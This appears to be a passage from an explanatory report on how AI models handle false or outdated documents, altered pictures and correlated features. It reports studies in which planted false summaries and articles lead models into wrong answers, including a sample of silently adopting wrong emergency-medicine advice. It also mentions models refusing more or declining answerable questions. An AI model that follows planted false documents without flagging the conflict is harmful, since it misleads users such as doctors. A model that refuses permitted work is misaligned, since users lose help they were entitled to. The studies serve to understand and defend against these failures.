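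The tasks are harder than most searches because the model has to piece together the true answer, while the false one is stated directly. In the run that the researchers used for comparisons, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right with the false summary present. When they kept the false summary but replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, it got 63 right. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post instead of a trade review raised the number from 12 to 35, so the source had some effect on the model's answers.

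A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number only to 28. Instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the trap was, but a user can do something similar by asking a model to check any summary against the original figures.

### A false document against a known fact

To study how a model handles documents that contradict its stored knowledge, researchers first have to establish what it can already answer correctly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, began with 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge. They kept the 142 that had a wrong option someone could plausibly believe. From these, they kept the 86 that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time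 without any document. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A language model then wrote a confident case for the wrong option without being told the option was wrong. The researchers turned this text into a casual LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article with citations and a formal paper.

One question describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and no audible heart sounds. The right treatment is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false documents instead recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The article dismisses the normal breath sounds because breath sounds are hard to assess in a noisy emergency room.

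In a multiple-choice experiment, the models read a false article or a false passage from one of two older test sets, then answered a question and justified their choice in a few sentences. They usually followed the false text, except in one of the older sets, whose claims were more obviously wrong. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict.

Luo and colleagues distinguish *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without registering a conflict, from *flagged adoption*, in which it points out the conflict but still follows the document. The invented responses below show the difference.

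| Behavior | Response to the stab-wound question |
|---|---|
| Silent adoption | Swollen neck veins and low blood pressure indicate pressure in the chest, so the next step is thoracentesis. |
| Flagged adoption | These signs normally suggest fluid around the heart, but the article recommends thoracentesis, so that is the answer. |
| Flagged and rejected | The article recommends thoracentesis, but missing heart sounds with normal breath sounds suggest fluid around the heart. The answer is pericardiocentesis. |

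Models that adopted the wrong answer more often did so without mentioning the conflict. Adopting it but flagging the conflict is less dangerous, because the flag gives a doctor a reason to check. This behavior was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. For every model, flagging the conflict was strongly associated with keeping the correct answer.

The conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek than in their justifications. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so an answer that mentions the conflict only there looks the same to the user as silent adoption. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with justifications that mentioned conflicts absent from its reasoning.

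The multiple-choice prompt doesn't specify whether to answer from the article or from general knowledge. A model that treats the question as a reading exercise is following the article faithfully when it answers "thoracentesis", so the rate at which models followed the documents is weak evidence that the documents changed what the models would recommend to a doctor. The models' failure to mention the conflict is harder to excuse, because a short note would help the user in either case.

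Luo and colleagues also put the documents in realistic requests, such as using the text to expand personal study notes or update an emergency department's protocol. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high. The other three models were about as willing to write the protocol as the notes.

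On the high-stakes requests, models flagged false claims much less often when the claims were plausible. The five models rated each document from 0, for a scientifically impossible claim, to 3, for one that agrees with established knowledge. They flagged nearly all of the documents rated 0 but only about a quarter of those rated 3, so they warned least often about the errors that users are least likely to catch. Because the ratings came from the same models rather than from experts, a rating of 3 may partly reflect the models' failure to recognize that the claim was false.

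### When the document should win

A model that always trusted its stored knowledge over a document would also be unreliable, because stored knowledge goes out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent under which courts deferred to federal agencies. All 12 models in the study were right nearly every time on medical questions whose answers had changed long ago. Accuracy was lower on those whose answers had changed recently, at 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5.

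Someone who pastes in a current guideline usually wants the model to follow it, and in tests, four Llama and Qwen models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. But when the models had answered correctly on their own, outdated documents overturned 30% of those answers for Llama and 37% for Qwen. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

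The useful skill is telling whether a document still applies. To test this skill alone, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice and changed only the date on which they were to answer. For example, a memo explaining *Chevron* is a sound basis for an answer in 2023 but not in 2025. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the researchers told the models when the old rule had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

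A lawyer who knows that a rule has changed should therefore give the model the date of the change as well as the date of the memo. This doesn't help a lawyer who hasn't heard of the change. Search software can put newer documents first. This reduced the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates in the software's records were accurate.

Dates seem to help more when the conflict is within the model's own memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined questions about who holds a position. A model may have stored both the old and the new holder and give the old one by default. When the newer fact was recoverable, adding a date to the prompt led four open-weight models to give it 61% to 81% of the time.

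### What a good answer contains

The right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine the search results for 458 questions and decide whether the results differed and, if so, why. The researchers specified how an answer should treat each case.

| Why the sources seem to differ | Example | A good answer |
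|---|---|---|
| They don't conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Gives the date without expressing needless doubt |
| Several answers are right | Who has the biggest airport? | Names the largest by area and the busiest by passengers |
| Opinions or findings differ | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Presents the debate neutrally |
| Some sources are outdated | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Gives the latest figure, perhaps noting older ones |
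| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Gives the correct date and disregards the false one |

More hedging is not always better. Cattan and colleagues found that models sometimes expressed uncertainty where sources agreed, yet gave only one side, or strongly favored one, where opinions differed. On questions with conflicting opinions or findings, a thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in the way the researchers specified only 36% of the time. When they told it what kind of conflict the question involved, it did so 88% of the time.

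The 36% may be too low. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment on most of the same questions using Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, and their automatic judge accepted 82% of the model's answers to such questions. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 answers to all kinds of question also found about 90% acceptable. But the judge wasn't given the search results, so it could easily have missed a viewpoint the answer left out.

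Models still have difficulty recognizing why sources disagree. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct category from the five for 70% of questions, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the publication dates did not significantly change Gemini 3.8 Flash's results, which suggests that it recognizes old pages from their content, such as the word "former" before a job title. When Khatri and colleagues planted one false page among sources that otherwise agreed, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the problem as misinformation in only 52% of cases.

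If the reason for a disagreement is unclear, a model can present both sides or ask the user what they meant, as Wan and colleagues suggest. For the coral snake question, it only needs to ask which snakes the user means. But if a doctor asks a model to put the thoracentesis article into an emergency protocol, the model should say that the article's central recommendation conflicts with its training, explain why the signs point to the heart, make clear which statements come from the article, and name a source the doctor can check.

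## Counting parts in altered pictures of familiar things

A picture can contradict a model's stored knowledge, just as a document can. A model shown the five-legged dog from the start of the report can recognize a dog and answer "four" without counting the legs.

A model that answers questions about pictures usually has a vision encoder, which divides the picture into small patches and turns them into tokens. A language model then processes these tokens together with the question. What it learned in training, such as the usual number of legs on a dog, can therefore influence its answer even when the picture shows something different.

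### A fourth stripe on a three-stripe logo

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models current in early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. All five correctly answered every question about 66 ordinary pictures of familiar subjects. When the researchers changed one detail at a time, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, average accuracy dropped to 17%.

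| Task | Example of a change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2% |
| Game boards | One row too many | 2% |
| Logos | A shoe with four stripes | 6% |
| Flags | One star missing | 9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing | 26% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 51% |

The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. The average score on the other six tasks was only 11%. For animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. The grid results suggest that this shortcut doesn't require knowledge of the world, because Vo and colleagues made up the patterns and more than half of the wrong counts still matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

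The models can answer correctly about ordinary pictures from knowledge alone, so their perfect scores there don't prove that they can count. Some of their errors on altered pictures could therefore come from weak counting. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, and a model counting 20 lines in an altered picture could easily be off by one.

Models count poorly when there are many objects, even if the objects have no usual number that could mislead them. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 60% of the pictures with the fewest objects but only 5% of those with the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75% to 20%. A test of how prior knowledge affects counting therefore needs small numbers, which a model should be able to count.

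### CounterCount's pairs of pictures

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most of the numbers small. They used an image generator to make a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then change the number of one part while keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint the same. A parrot might get four legs, or a car six wheels. People checked every picture and had the generator redo any that were unclear. This produced 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from giraffes to the Starbucks logo.

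The main test was multiple choice, and the options always included the normal number and the number in the altered picture. For the four-legged parrot, the options would be two, three, four and five, in random order.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary pictures but slightly below average on altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on altered pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only other commercial model in the test, also scored below them.

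The human scores are majority votes among 25 people per picture, so they are higher than a typical individual's. If each person had an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But individuals probably did well too. The participants had passed a trial that allowed at most about one error in eight, and most of its pictures were altered. Vo and colleagues found that people could count the legs of altered animals almost perfectly after two seconds, although people under time limits scored as low as about 45% on parts of that harder test.

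### What the wrong answers have in common

On the altered pictures, the 16 models gave the right number 49.5% of the time, the normal number 39.1% of the time and some other number 11.4% of the time. The normal number therefore made up 77% of the wrong answers.

Weak counting alone would produce the normal number less often than this. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would choose it a third of the time. Counting errors are more likely to be near misses, but if those fell equally on both sides of the true count, they would give the normal number at most half the time. A model that is off by one on a five-legged dog would answer six about as often as four, and on a four-legged parrot it would answer three or five, never the normal two.

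The pattern held without answer options. When models had to complete a sentence with their own number, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the normal number 39.3% of the time, which is about 74% of their errors.

On altered pictures, accuracy also fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more. On ordinary pictures, it varied between 76% and 100% with no downward trend. If the models had been counting in both cases, accuracy should have fallen in both. They probably recalled many of the answers for the ordinary pictures, so the 91.6% overstates how well they count. The decline on altered pictures suggests that weak counting causes some of the errors, especially for larger numbers.

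Accuracy also varied by subject. Models counted correctly in 20% of altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures and gave the normal number in 73%. For buildings, the figures were 82% and 9%. This fits the correlated-categories explanation, since an insect nearly always has six legs while cottages vary in their number of chimneys. Flags fit it less well, because their designs are fixed but models still got 78% of the altered ones right, perhaps because a second red circle on the Japanese flag is large and stands apart from the first.

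### Missing parts and extra parts

Models overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed parts, such as one of an animal's four legs, models gave the normal number 64% to 67% of the time, depending on how many were missing. When the researchers added parts, the figure was 22% to 36%.

Unlike an added part, a missing leg gives the model nothing to detect but background. This is a problem for anyone using a model to inspect products or equipment, because inspections are often meant to find missing parts. If a model reports the normal number of screws in a photograph, that is weak evidence that none has fallen out if it could have given the same number without using the photograph.

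### Four attempts to make models look

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce models' tendency to answer with the normal number of parts. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, on altered pictures in the multiple-choice test.

| Change | Models tested | Right answers | Normal-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
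| Warn that pictures may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allow thinking | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Each change helped, but none recovered more than about a tenth of the 42 points that models lost between ordinary and altered pictures.

Blurring makes the animal or object harder to recognize while leaving its parts countable, so the gain suggests that recognizing the subject contributes to the error. The test doesn't isolate this effect, because the sharp areas also show the model where to look, and a leg can still reveal that the subject is a bird. Vo and colleagues got a much larger gain, of 21 points, by removing the background. However, their models had more room to improve, and for a logo the background included the shoe or car that revealed the brand.

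Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question left accuracy almost unchanged, so the picture alone is enough for the model to recall the normal number of parts. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that this knowledge must come from the visual side of the model, but the result doesn't establish that, because a model could recognize a parrot in the picture and then use a fact it learned from text.

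The warning told models that some counts might be unrealistic and that they should count only what was visible. It raised their average accuracy to 53.8%, while people's accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. A user who suspects that a picture is unusual therefore gains only a little accuracy by telling the model.

Thinking was off in the main test. The test with thinking covered only two small and two larger open-weight models, with one run each, so it gives little idea of what the leading commercial models could do with more time. Vo and colleagues found that, on a subset of their questions, accuracy rose to about 40% with longer thinking and then declined. Harder questions may have led to longer thinking, so the decline doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused errors.

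### Information the model has but does not use

Attention offers a way to check whether a model uses the relevant part of a picture. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention went to the counted parts as the model answered. Attention to those parts was 35% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the model's attention directly. They doubled or tripled the weight of the counted parts in 5% to 10% of the model's attention heads, the units that each calculate their own set of attention weights. A head calculates these weights from a score for each token, and adding log 2 to a token's score doubles its weight before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In some versions, the researchers also hid the rest of the picture from the same heads.

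Accuracy rose in all 14 open-weight models, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. The method added nothing to the picture, so some of the information needed for a right answer must already have been available. But the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best, so the gains are upper estimates for this method. They also needed to know in advance where the counted parts were, and an ordinary user's software would not have that information.

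Vo and colleagues found stronger evidence that vision encoders capture the number of legs. They trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it identified the number correctly 95% of the time. Answering one narrow question is easier than answering any question, as a general-purpose model must, but the result still makes it unlikely that the encoders miss the extra leg.

Larger models in the same family usually did better on CounterCount's altered pictures, though in the Gemma 3 family they did worse. Vo and colleagues had earlier found signs that larger models also did worse in two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, where they gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which models will count altered pictures correctly.

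### Newer models with thinking switched on

CounterCount tested few commercial models and none of the strongest, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. All its pictures came from an image generator. The human scores show that the pictures were clear enough for people to count the parts, but models might do better or worse on real photographs, such as one of a dog that has lost a leg.

*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with thinking on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' test. Qwen3.8-27B got 74.7% right, Claude Haiku 5.5 62.8%, GPT-6 Luna 50.8% and Gemma-4-31B 45.8%. Because this is only a sample of the original questions, the comparison with the 17% from 2025 is rough, but the improvement is large. Qwen's 29-point lead over Gemma is surprising, because Gemma was slightly ahead on CounterCount without thinking.

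Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B further.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 74.7% |
| Majority of five answers | 74.7% |
| Zooming in, two methods | 60.4% and 72.4% |
| Finer patches | 78.4% |
| Counting procedure | 81.0% |
| Finer patches and counting procedure | 91.1% |

Taking the majority of five answers made no difference, as expected if the model tends to repeat the same wrong number. Finer patches give the model more detail from the whole picture, and the counting procedure gives it steps to follow. Together they added 16 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. For the last three rows, the researchers built the changes into the model's parameters. When they instead enlarged the picture and put the steps in the request, accuracy was 87.0%, still well above thinking alone.

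The model wrote the procedure after reviewing its errors on other pictures from the same test, so the steps may work better on these questions than on others. Still, the gain is good evidence that following a procedure helps here, as it does with long sums. A model that works through the parts in order is less likely to give the wrong answer that prior knowledge suggests.

### When image tools help

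The evidence that zooming in helps is mixed. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave eight models enlarged or cropped views of the altered area. The better of the two views raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered it for most of the open-weight models. These results are averages over five kinds of task, only one of which was counting.

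On the counting task, the enlarged view lowered the models' average accuracy by 3.1 points. A close-up of one leg doesn't show how many there are, so the model still has to find and count the others. The test was harder than ordinary use because the prompts mentioned the normal case before asking the question. Showing the ordinary picture beside the altered one improved counting, but users rarely have the ordinary one.

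Sun and colleagues prepared the enlarged views in advance, but a model with its own tools doesn't always use them. In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini could crop and zoom but did so on only about 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 2 points, to 25%. It was more accurate when it spent longer using the tools. Counting a dog's legs looks too easy to need a tool, so a user who wants a careful count should ask for one explicitly.

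Tools also fail to fix weak counting when the objects have no normal number. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact count for 32.2% of pictures without tools, 35.7% when it could tag the objects, and 25.2% when it could only crop the picture.

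## Separating features that usually occur together

A model that is shown a five-legged dog and says it has four legs has probably inferred the number from the kind of animal. Models can make similar inferences when they write answers or draw pictures, and they make mistakes when a user asks for one feature without another that usually comes with it.

Such a request can involve only familiar things. Clocks are common in pictures and "7:15" is common in text, but few pictures show a clock at 7:15. Suppose an image generator has trained on 10,000 pictures of clocks, 15 of which show 7:15. If the rest show times from all around the dial, rarity alone predicts that the generator will often draw the wrong time, without favoring any particular one. If half of the rest show 10:10, 7:15 is just as rare, but the correlated-categories explanation predicts that most of the errors will be 10:10.

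### Surnames that predict a birthplace

In real text, surnames correlate with places. For example, people whose surnames end in "kov" often come from Russia. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such correlations using invented people, so they could control how strong the correlation was. They created 20,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They trained small language models on 10,000 of them, using 50 differently worded descriptions of each.

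Each surname had a matching value for an attribute. A person received the matching value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. Suppose the surname Howell matches the city of Camden and there are 200 cities. At ρ = 0, one Howell in 200 comes from Camden. At ρ = 0.9, the share is 0.9 + 0.1/200, or just over 90%.

Wang and colleagues asked the models where people from the training data were born, then asked the same about new people they had created by changing the middle names. The new people don't appear in the data, so any city a model gives for them is a hallucination. When surname and birth city were strongly correlated in the training data, the models tended to give the city that matched the surname.

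The researchers tested several methods of telling the two groups of answers apart, using the probabilities of the model's words, its attention or its internal state. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. The results were similar when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

When ρ = 0, an unfamiliar name gives no clue to the city, so checking a model's confidence can help distinguish guesses from remembered facts. When ρ = 0.9, the surname alone makes one city about 90% likely, so the model can appear as confident in a guess as in a remembered fact.

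In one sense this confidence is justified. If a Howell from the same population were missing from the training data, "Camden" would be right nine times out of ten. In ordinary use, the confidence harms people who are exceptions, such as a Howell from Boston, because a wrong answer about them looks as certain as a right answer about anyone else.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a much simpler type of model has this problem. The model learns to predict a label of +1 or −1 for points on a sphere. In one region, 99% of the labels are +1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With enough data, the model's output there approaches 0.98 even for points it has never seen. A check that flags outputs closer to zero than some cutoff will miss these guesses if the cutoff is below 0.98. A model that only memorized its data would be easy to check but could not generalize. The proof extends to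 very wide neural networks only under idealized conditions, so it helps explain the results for language models but doesn't guarantee them.

### Refusing the wrong questions

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unfamiliar people to the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 people the models had learned about and 5,000 people the models had not.

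As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals, and the models hardly ever stated a false attribute for a known person. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

A likely reason is that the unknown people had similar names, so only the full name can show whether a person is known. When the surname already predicts most of the answers, a model gains less from learning the full name. The experiment is good evidence that a strong link between surname and birthplace makes known and unknown people harder to tell apart, but not that models replace a known person's birthplace with the usual one for the surname, which rarely happened.

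The evidence from real models is less clear. Wang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA. They could not set ρ, so they took the Wikipedia articles that mention either the subject of the question or the model's answer, and measured what share mention both. Models were more confident and repeated themselves more when this overlap was high, even when they were wrong. In the group with the highest overlap, most detection methods were barely better than chance on the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

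When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association's overlap with "computer scientist" is 7.9%, compared with 1.0% for the academy. But its overlap with Adve's name is also higher, at 0.06% compared with 0.02%, so the error doesn't prove that a general link overrode a specific one. Correct answers also normally have high overlap, so this measure can't isolate misleading links.

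### When a model ignores part of a request

A request often combines several conditions, and a model may act on only some of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. In a prompt with conditions A and B, A overshadows B when

p(y|AB) ≈ p(y|A)

The left side is the probability of an answer *y* given both A and B, and the right side is its probability given A alone. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the model answers as if B were not there.

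For example, Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, because "AI scientist" had overshadowed "female". The table compares how often the training data mention the usual combination and the requested one.

| Request | Error | Usual combination | Requested combination |
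|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | Named two men | 431 | 0 |
| Male nurses | Included a woman | 112,177 | 5,124 |
| Who was *not* a physicist known for relativity? | Named Albert Einstein | 11,365 | 7,265 |

Rarity could explain the first error, but it explains the others less well, because the data contain thousands of mentions of the requested combination. In the Einstein example, the usual combination is only 1.6 times as common as the requested one. However, these are selected examples, and models may handle the word "not" poorly for other reasons.

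### A law for overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the researchers propose a formula for how often overshadowing causes errors:

R(P) = α log(P/P꜀)

*P* is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. In one of the training sets, five events are in Dubai and a sixth is in Istanbul, so *P* is 5. *R*, the relative hallucination rate, is how often the model gives the common answer when the rare one is right, divided by how often it gives the common answer when that is right. If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of Dubai events and 45% of Istanbul events, *R* is 50%. The constant α sets how steeply *R* rises, and *P*꜀ is the value of *P* at which the predicted *R* is zero.

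In the 2024 experiments, for example, Llama-2-7B had a rate of 51.2% on questions about event locations at a ratio of 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1. With base-10 logarithms, α is the rise over this tenfold increase, or 23.2 percentage points. Solving 51.2 = 23.2 × log(10/*P*꜀) gives *P*꜀ ≈ 0.062. At 50:1, the formula then predicts 23.2 × log(50/0.062), or about 67.4%, and the measured rate was 67.8%.

The same calculation works less well for GPT-J-6B.

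| Ratio | Llama-2-7B, predicted | Llama-2-7B, measured | GPT-J-6B, predicted | GPT-J-6B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25:1 | 60.4% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| 50:1 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 61.8% | 52.4% |

The formula can't hold at every ratio. For Llama-2-7B, it predicts a rate of 28% even when neither answer is more common, and a rate of 100% at about 1,270:1.

To fit the law, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, varying the ratio from 2:1 to 100:1 and keeping other conditions fixed. They then used the law to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts about times, locations and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%.

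These fine-tuning sets help to separate overshadowing from plain rarity. Each group contained one example with the rare answer, whether it had two common examples or a hundred. With more common examples, the model more often replaced the rare answer with the common one, even though the number of rare examples hadn't changed. A further test would keep the ratio at 100:1 and increase both numbers, to see whether more examples of the rare answer make the model less likely to replace it.

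The researchers propose laws of the same form for model size and for the relative length of the surrounding text. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box has no chance of being alive when the box is opened. But when a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, the usual answer for a living cat.

The 2024 study found higher rates in larger models overall, but not consistently within the Pythia family. At 100:1, the rate was 95.8% for the smallest Pythia model and 92.7% for the largest.

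### Giving the ignored word more weight

If a model is ignoring a word, removing that word should hardly change the answer. Zhang and colleagues use this to find these overshadowed words. To correct the answer, they take the log probability of each possible next token with the word included and subtract its log probability with the word removed.

Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio a probability of 40% with the word "African" in the question and 50% without it. It gives a suitable African researcher 10% with the word and 1% without it. Subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, so Bengio scores 0.8 and the African researcher scores 10. The African researcher scores higher because that answer depends on the word "African", which had too little effect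 on the model's original ranking.

The method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on invented facts about when events happened from 41.4% to 65.0%. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. Chat users, who can't subtract probabilities, can instead ask the question again without the important condition. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model may have ignored the condition.

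### Fewer errors when the wrong person is famous

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found the opposite of the simplest prediction from overshadowing, which is that a famous name will displace a less famous one. They used a language model to help write 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

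Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. They tested four models without search, each at two thinking settings. In all eight combinations, the models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The table shows three of these combinations.

| Model | Error rate, wrong candidate more famous | Error rate, other questions |
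|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

A likely reason is that models have more information about famous people, so they can more easily rule one out when a fact doesn't fit. This benefit could outweigh any tendency to choose the famous name. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from links between a person and a particular institution, award or field, rather than from fame itself.

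These results show that fame alone is a poor guide to which person a model will wrongly choose. They don't refute the log-linear law, which concerns how often a particular answer follows similar text in the training data, because Wikipedia views and page length don't measure that.

Many of the errors also involved facts that the models knew. Hu and colleagues asked separately whether the deciding fact applied to each scientist. In 61% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking had answered both questions correctly. Claude's error rate was 19% when it got both right and 40% when it did not, so missing knowledge still mattered. High thinking reduced Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

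As in the surname experiment, confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong. Three methods based on uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at detecting a small Llama model's errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking the model's answers against both profiles scored 0.99.

Models make similar errors on questions that require no obscure facts. Many advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, although the car has to get there too. The usual association between short distances and walking seems to outweigh the purpose of the trip. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The training data are not public, so Hu and colleagues could not check whether the tempting answer was more common there.

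### Clocks that show ten past ten

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, asked image generators for clocks showing various times and recorded the times on the readable ones. For four generators, the most common time was 10:10.

| Generator | Images | Share of readable clocks showing 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
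| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |

A 12-hour dial can show 720 different times to the minute, so evenly distributed errors would produce 10:10 about 0.14% of the time. The correlated-categories explanation predicts the concentration at 10:10. It probably arises because watch advertisements so often show that time, but Güzelant and colleagues did not count the times shown in the generators' training images.

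Each prompt in the main test specified a time on the quarter hour. A clock counted as correct if both hands were within 6° of the right position (one minute for the minute hand). Four image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Describing the position of each hand in words didn't help Stable Diffusion 2.1, so better wording may not help users much.

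An unbalanced set of training pictures can't be the whole explanation. Güzelant and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,406 pictures covering nearly every clock time, with an average of about 14.5 pictures per time but only about six for 10:10. When the time was written as ordinary text, accuracy still stayed below 1%.

When the generator received the angles of the hands instead, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which software read the clocks. At 7:15, the hour hand is at 217.5° and the minute hand is at 90°, measured clockwise from 12. The researchers represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° have nearly the same values. They also guided the generator's attention to the hands during training, and accuracy was much lower without this guidance.

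The generator therefore seems to have trouble turning a written time into the positions of a clock's hands. The link between clocks and 10:10 could explain what it draws when it gets the time wrong. It would be useful to check whether the wrong clocks still cluster at 10:10 after the additional training with written times.

Image generators fail in a similar way when asked for part of a round object, such as 40% of a pizza. Four generators often drew a whole object or a conventional slice, and the amount they drew barely correlated with the amount requested. They came within 10 percentage points of the request about 20% of the time, roughly as often as if they had drawn half a pizza every time.

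### Common things in rare combinations

Pictures of milk in a wine glass are rare, although milk and wine glasses are each common in pictures. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can draw such combinations, using 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. A language model supplied a more common counterpart for each pair, and another model scored each picture from 0 to 1 for whether it contained both concepts in the right relationship.

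All ten open-weight generators scored lower on rare pairs (0.80 to 0.90) than on common ones (0.92 to 0.99), with an average drop of 0.12. A version of the generator BAGEL that reasons before drawing had the smallest drop, 0.07, while the ordinary version dropped 0.15. These results support the view that rare combinations are harder, but some of the drop could be because the common pairs contain concepts that are easier to draw.

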